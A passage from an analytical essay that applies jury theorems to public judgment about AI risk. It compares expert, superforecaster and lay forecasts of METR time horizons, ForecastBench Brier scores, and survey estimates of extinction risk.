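| If its builders are afraid, I should be | A halt | Clears at 10% only | Clears at 10% only | Clears at 10% only | Warnings reached millions, but nobody has tested the inference |

The ratings all rest on argument. The evidence covers how many people use a rule, and sometimes whether the rule is sound, but no study has recorded which policy people who use each rule choose. For example, the 48% who want a pause may want one for many different reasons.

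Four of the six rules get stuck at unrestricted release. A group whose members use only those four rules would stay there even if the chance of catastrophe were 10%, when unrestricted release is the worst of the four policies. Adding one person who worries about misuse could move the group to restricted access, the best of the four policies.

If the chance is 1%, all six rules get stuck at unrestricted release, because restricted access and a halt would both do more harm. Only outside testing would be an improvement, and none of the rules leads to it. The accountant in the earlier example would propose it immediately.

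## How accurate have lay forecasts about AI been?

The ratings of the six rules assumed a chance of catastrophe, and they don't show how often people who use such rules are right about AI. Applying a jury theorem requires that frequency. Estimating a voter's competence means comparing her answers with known outcomes, and we don't yet know whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The closest questions that have resolved, or soon will, are about how fast AI systems are improving, and someone could answer those well but still judge badly what the improvement will lead to.

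### What three groups expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It puts the same questions to members of the American public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, though on geopolitical questions.

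The public group had about 1,400 members when the panel began in 2025. It was not quite a random sample, because most members had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute reweighted their answers to match the national population, but if engaged participants forecast better than other people, the results overstate the public's accuracy.

One question in the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026 concerned a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before an AI system's chance of completing it falls to 80%. That length is the system's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

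| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a system first manages eight-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The public therefore expected it to double in a little over eight months, and the other two groups expected a doubling about every seven months. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons on software tasks doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is the experts' median. Progress has been faster recently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which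 would take the horizon to about 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. The experts and superforecasters thus expected roughly the long-run pace, and the public expected a slightly slower one. All three forecasts fell well short of the recent pace.

### How the forecasts have fared so far

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress had passed the public's median forecast within three weeks of the survey's start, with more than seven months of the year left.

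The public's median was also the closest of the three to that figure. This seems to be the only comparison on an AI question from 2025 or 2026 in which lay people did better than experts. Their lead is unlikely to last, because the question was about the longest horizon of the year, which can only rise as METR measures better systems. The public's median will remain closer than the experts' only if the final figure is below 3.2 hours.

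| Final figure for 2026 | Public misses by | Experts miss by | Superforecasters miss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (as in May) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 hours | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6.4 hours (doubling every four months) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The later evidence points to the lower rows. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart. He also compares companies' internal data with what a general index of AI ability would predict for METR's measure. His ratios imply a predicted horizon of roughly 9 hours for OpenAI's systems and 6 for Google's, though he distrusts these extrapolations. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

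If the final figure is around 6 hours, all three medians were about half that or less, and the public's extra error of 0.4 hours hardly matters. The groups differ much more on the eight-hour question. If a system reaches eight hours in 2027 or 2028, the public's median will be about ten years too late and the experts' two or three.

Experts who work on the measure have also guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecasts for software "much too conservative". METR's estimate was very uncertain, though, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

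### Is the benchmark a fair test of lay judgment?

A three-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for three hours. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear criteria that a computer can check. Someone who knew how AI performs in an office, but not how METR builds its tests, could reasonably have forecast a much lower figure than the true one.

A citizen who believed that AI codes well but lacks judgment would have been broadly right, but she would have received no credit for it on the question about time horizons. The companies' own data support her belief. Naam calculates that systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tasks and tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of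 two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

The measure can also change after people have made their forecasts. METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026, and the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. A correction that lowered the May figure by 4% would put it back below the public's forecast of three hours.

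Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This might have justified expecting a slowdown after the half-hour mark, but it does less to justify the forecasts here, because the horizon was already 1.5 hours when the survey began.

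### From a median to a share of people

To apply a jury theorem to forecasts in hours, one has to turn them into votes by choosing a threshold t and asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the longest 80% horizon in 2026 be more than t hours?" People whose forecasts are above t would vote yes, and those whose forecasts are below t would vote no. If the true figure is x, the group's competence on this question is the share of forecasts on the same side of t as x.

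A group's median forecast shows only whether the share of the group on the right side of a threshold is above or below one half. At least half the group is wrong if the threshold lies between the median and the actual value, and at least half is right if the median and the actual value are both above the threshold or both below it. The public's median is 3 hours and the actual value is at least 3.1, so at least half of the public is wrong on the question "more than 3.05 hours?", while at least half of the experts and of the superforecasters are right. At least half of each group is right on "more than 2 hours?", and at least half of each will be wrong on "more than 4 hours?" if the actual value reaches 6.4.

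How far the share is from one half matters a great deal, but the median does not show it. For example, two large populations could both have a median of 3 hours even if everybody in the first says 3 hours, while in the second 49% say 1 hour, 2% say 3 and 49% say 5.

| Question, if the true figure is 3.1 hours | Everybody says 3 | Forecasts split between 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 hours? | 100% right | 51% right |
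| More than 3.05 hours? | 0% right | 49% right |

A vote by 101 people from the first population would always be right on the first question and always wrong on the second. A vote by 101 people from the second population would be right 58% of the time on the first question and 42% of the time on the second. Both populations have the same published medians, so the institute's figures aren't enough to apply Condorcet's formula. Applying it requires the full distribution of answers, or at least the share on each side of the threshold.

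For some questions, the institute does publish the shares of respondents who gave particular answers. For example, 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. If 101 people drawn independently from the public voted on whether the effect will be positive, the majority would be right about 5% of the time if it is and about 95% of the time if it isn't. For experts, the figures would be about 94% and 6%. Which group looks competent therefore depends on the outcome, which won't be clear until the 2040s.

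The time-horizon question has a similar weakness. If the horizon keeps growing fast, anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will score well, just as someone who calls every system dangerous is right about the dangerous ones. We would also need questions where progress was slower than expected to tell whether the public's caution is a mistake or a habit that sometimes produces accurate forecasts.

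A jury theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the voters, and one of the panel's main questions has no such answer. The question was how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a date of 2050. A citizen who answers this question is predicting what experts will believe, and she could get that wrong even if she is right about AI.

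### Forecasts on other subjects

Graded lay forecasts are easier to find on general questions than on questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes ForecastBench, which compares AI models' forecasts of real-world events with people's. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the median public forecaster ranked 22nd on the ForecastBench leaderboard, behind many of the models, while superforecasters were still ahead of every model.

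ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081, and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

A Brier score, unlike a median, puts a lower limit on competence. A forecaster who gives 50% or less to what actually happened scores at least 0.25 on that question. If her average score is B, she can have done this on at most a share 4B of the questions, so she gave more than 50% to what happened at least `1 − 4B` of the time. If the published scores are simple averages, superforecasters were right in this sense at least 68% of the time and GPT-4.5 at least 60%. A score of 0.125 or worse doesn't guarantee that a forecaster was right more than half the time, though she may have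 been right far more often than that.

These results show that a group chosen for its past accuracy forecasts better than the public on familiar kinds of questions. They do not show that ordinary forecasters fail Condorcet's requirement, since it is possible to rank 22nd and still be right most of the time.

### How likely do people think extinction is?

Coleman and colleagues ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The American participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. They thought the chance would need to be about 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. To be consistent with their estimates, at least half of the Americans would have had to say yes if asked whether the chance was above 4%, and at least half would have had to say no if asked whether it was above 6%. Nobody knows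 which answer to either question is correct.

In the surveys already described, the share of Americans who took the danger from AI seriously ranged from 27% to 63%, depending on the question. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an older survey, from June 2023, that found much less alarm. Most of its 402 American respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

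Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2026, but much of the spread in answers probably comes from differences between the questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently call it unlikely, describe the risk as moderate and say that she doesn't worry about it. Temperament also seems to matter. In the 2023 survey, lonelier and more neurotic people had a more negative view of AI's effect on the world, while people familiar with technology had a more positive one. We can learn little about AI from such differences, but they should partly cancel out in a varied panel.

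Nobody can score these estimates or the experts' estimates yet. The superforecasters' record on geopolitics and the experts' knowledge of AI may be reasons to listen to them, but neither group has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Waiting will not settle the matter fairly. If humanity dies out, the higher forecasts will have been better, but nobody will be left to score them. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast of zero will get a perfect Brier score of 0, a forecast of 5% will get 0.0025, and a forecast of 15% will get 0.0225, even if the chance really was 15%.
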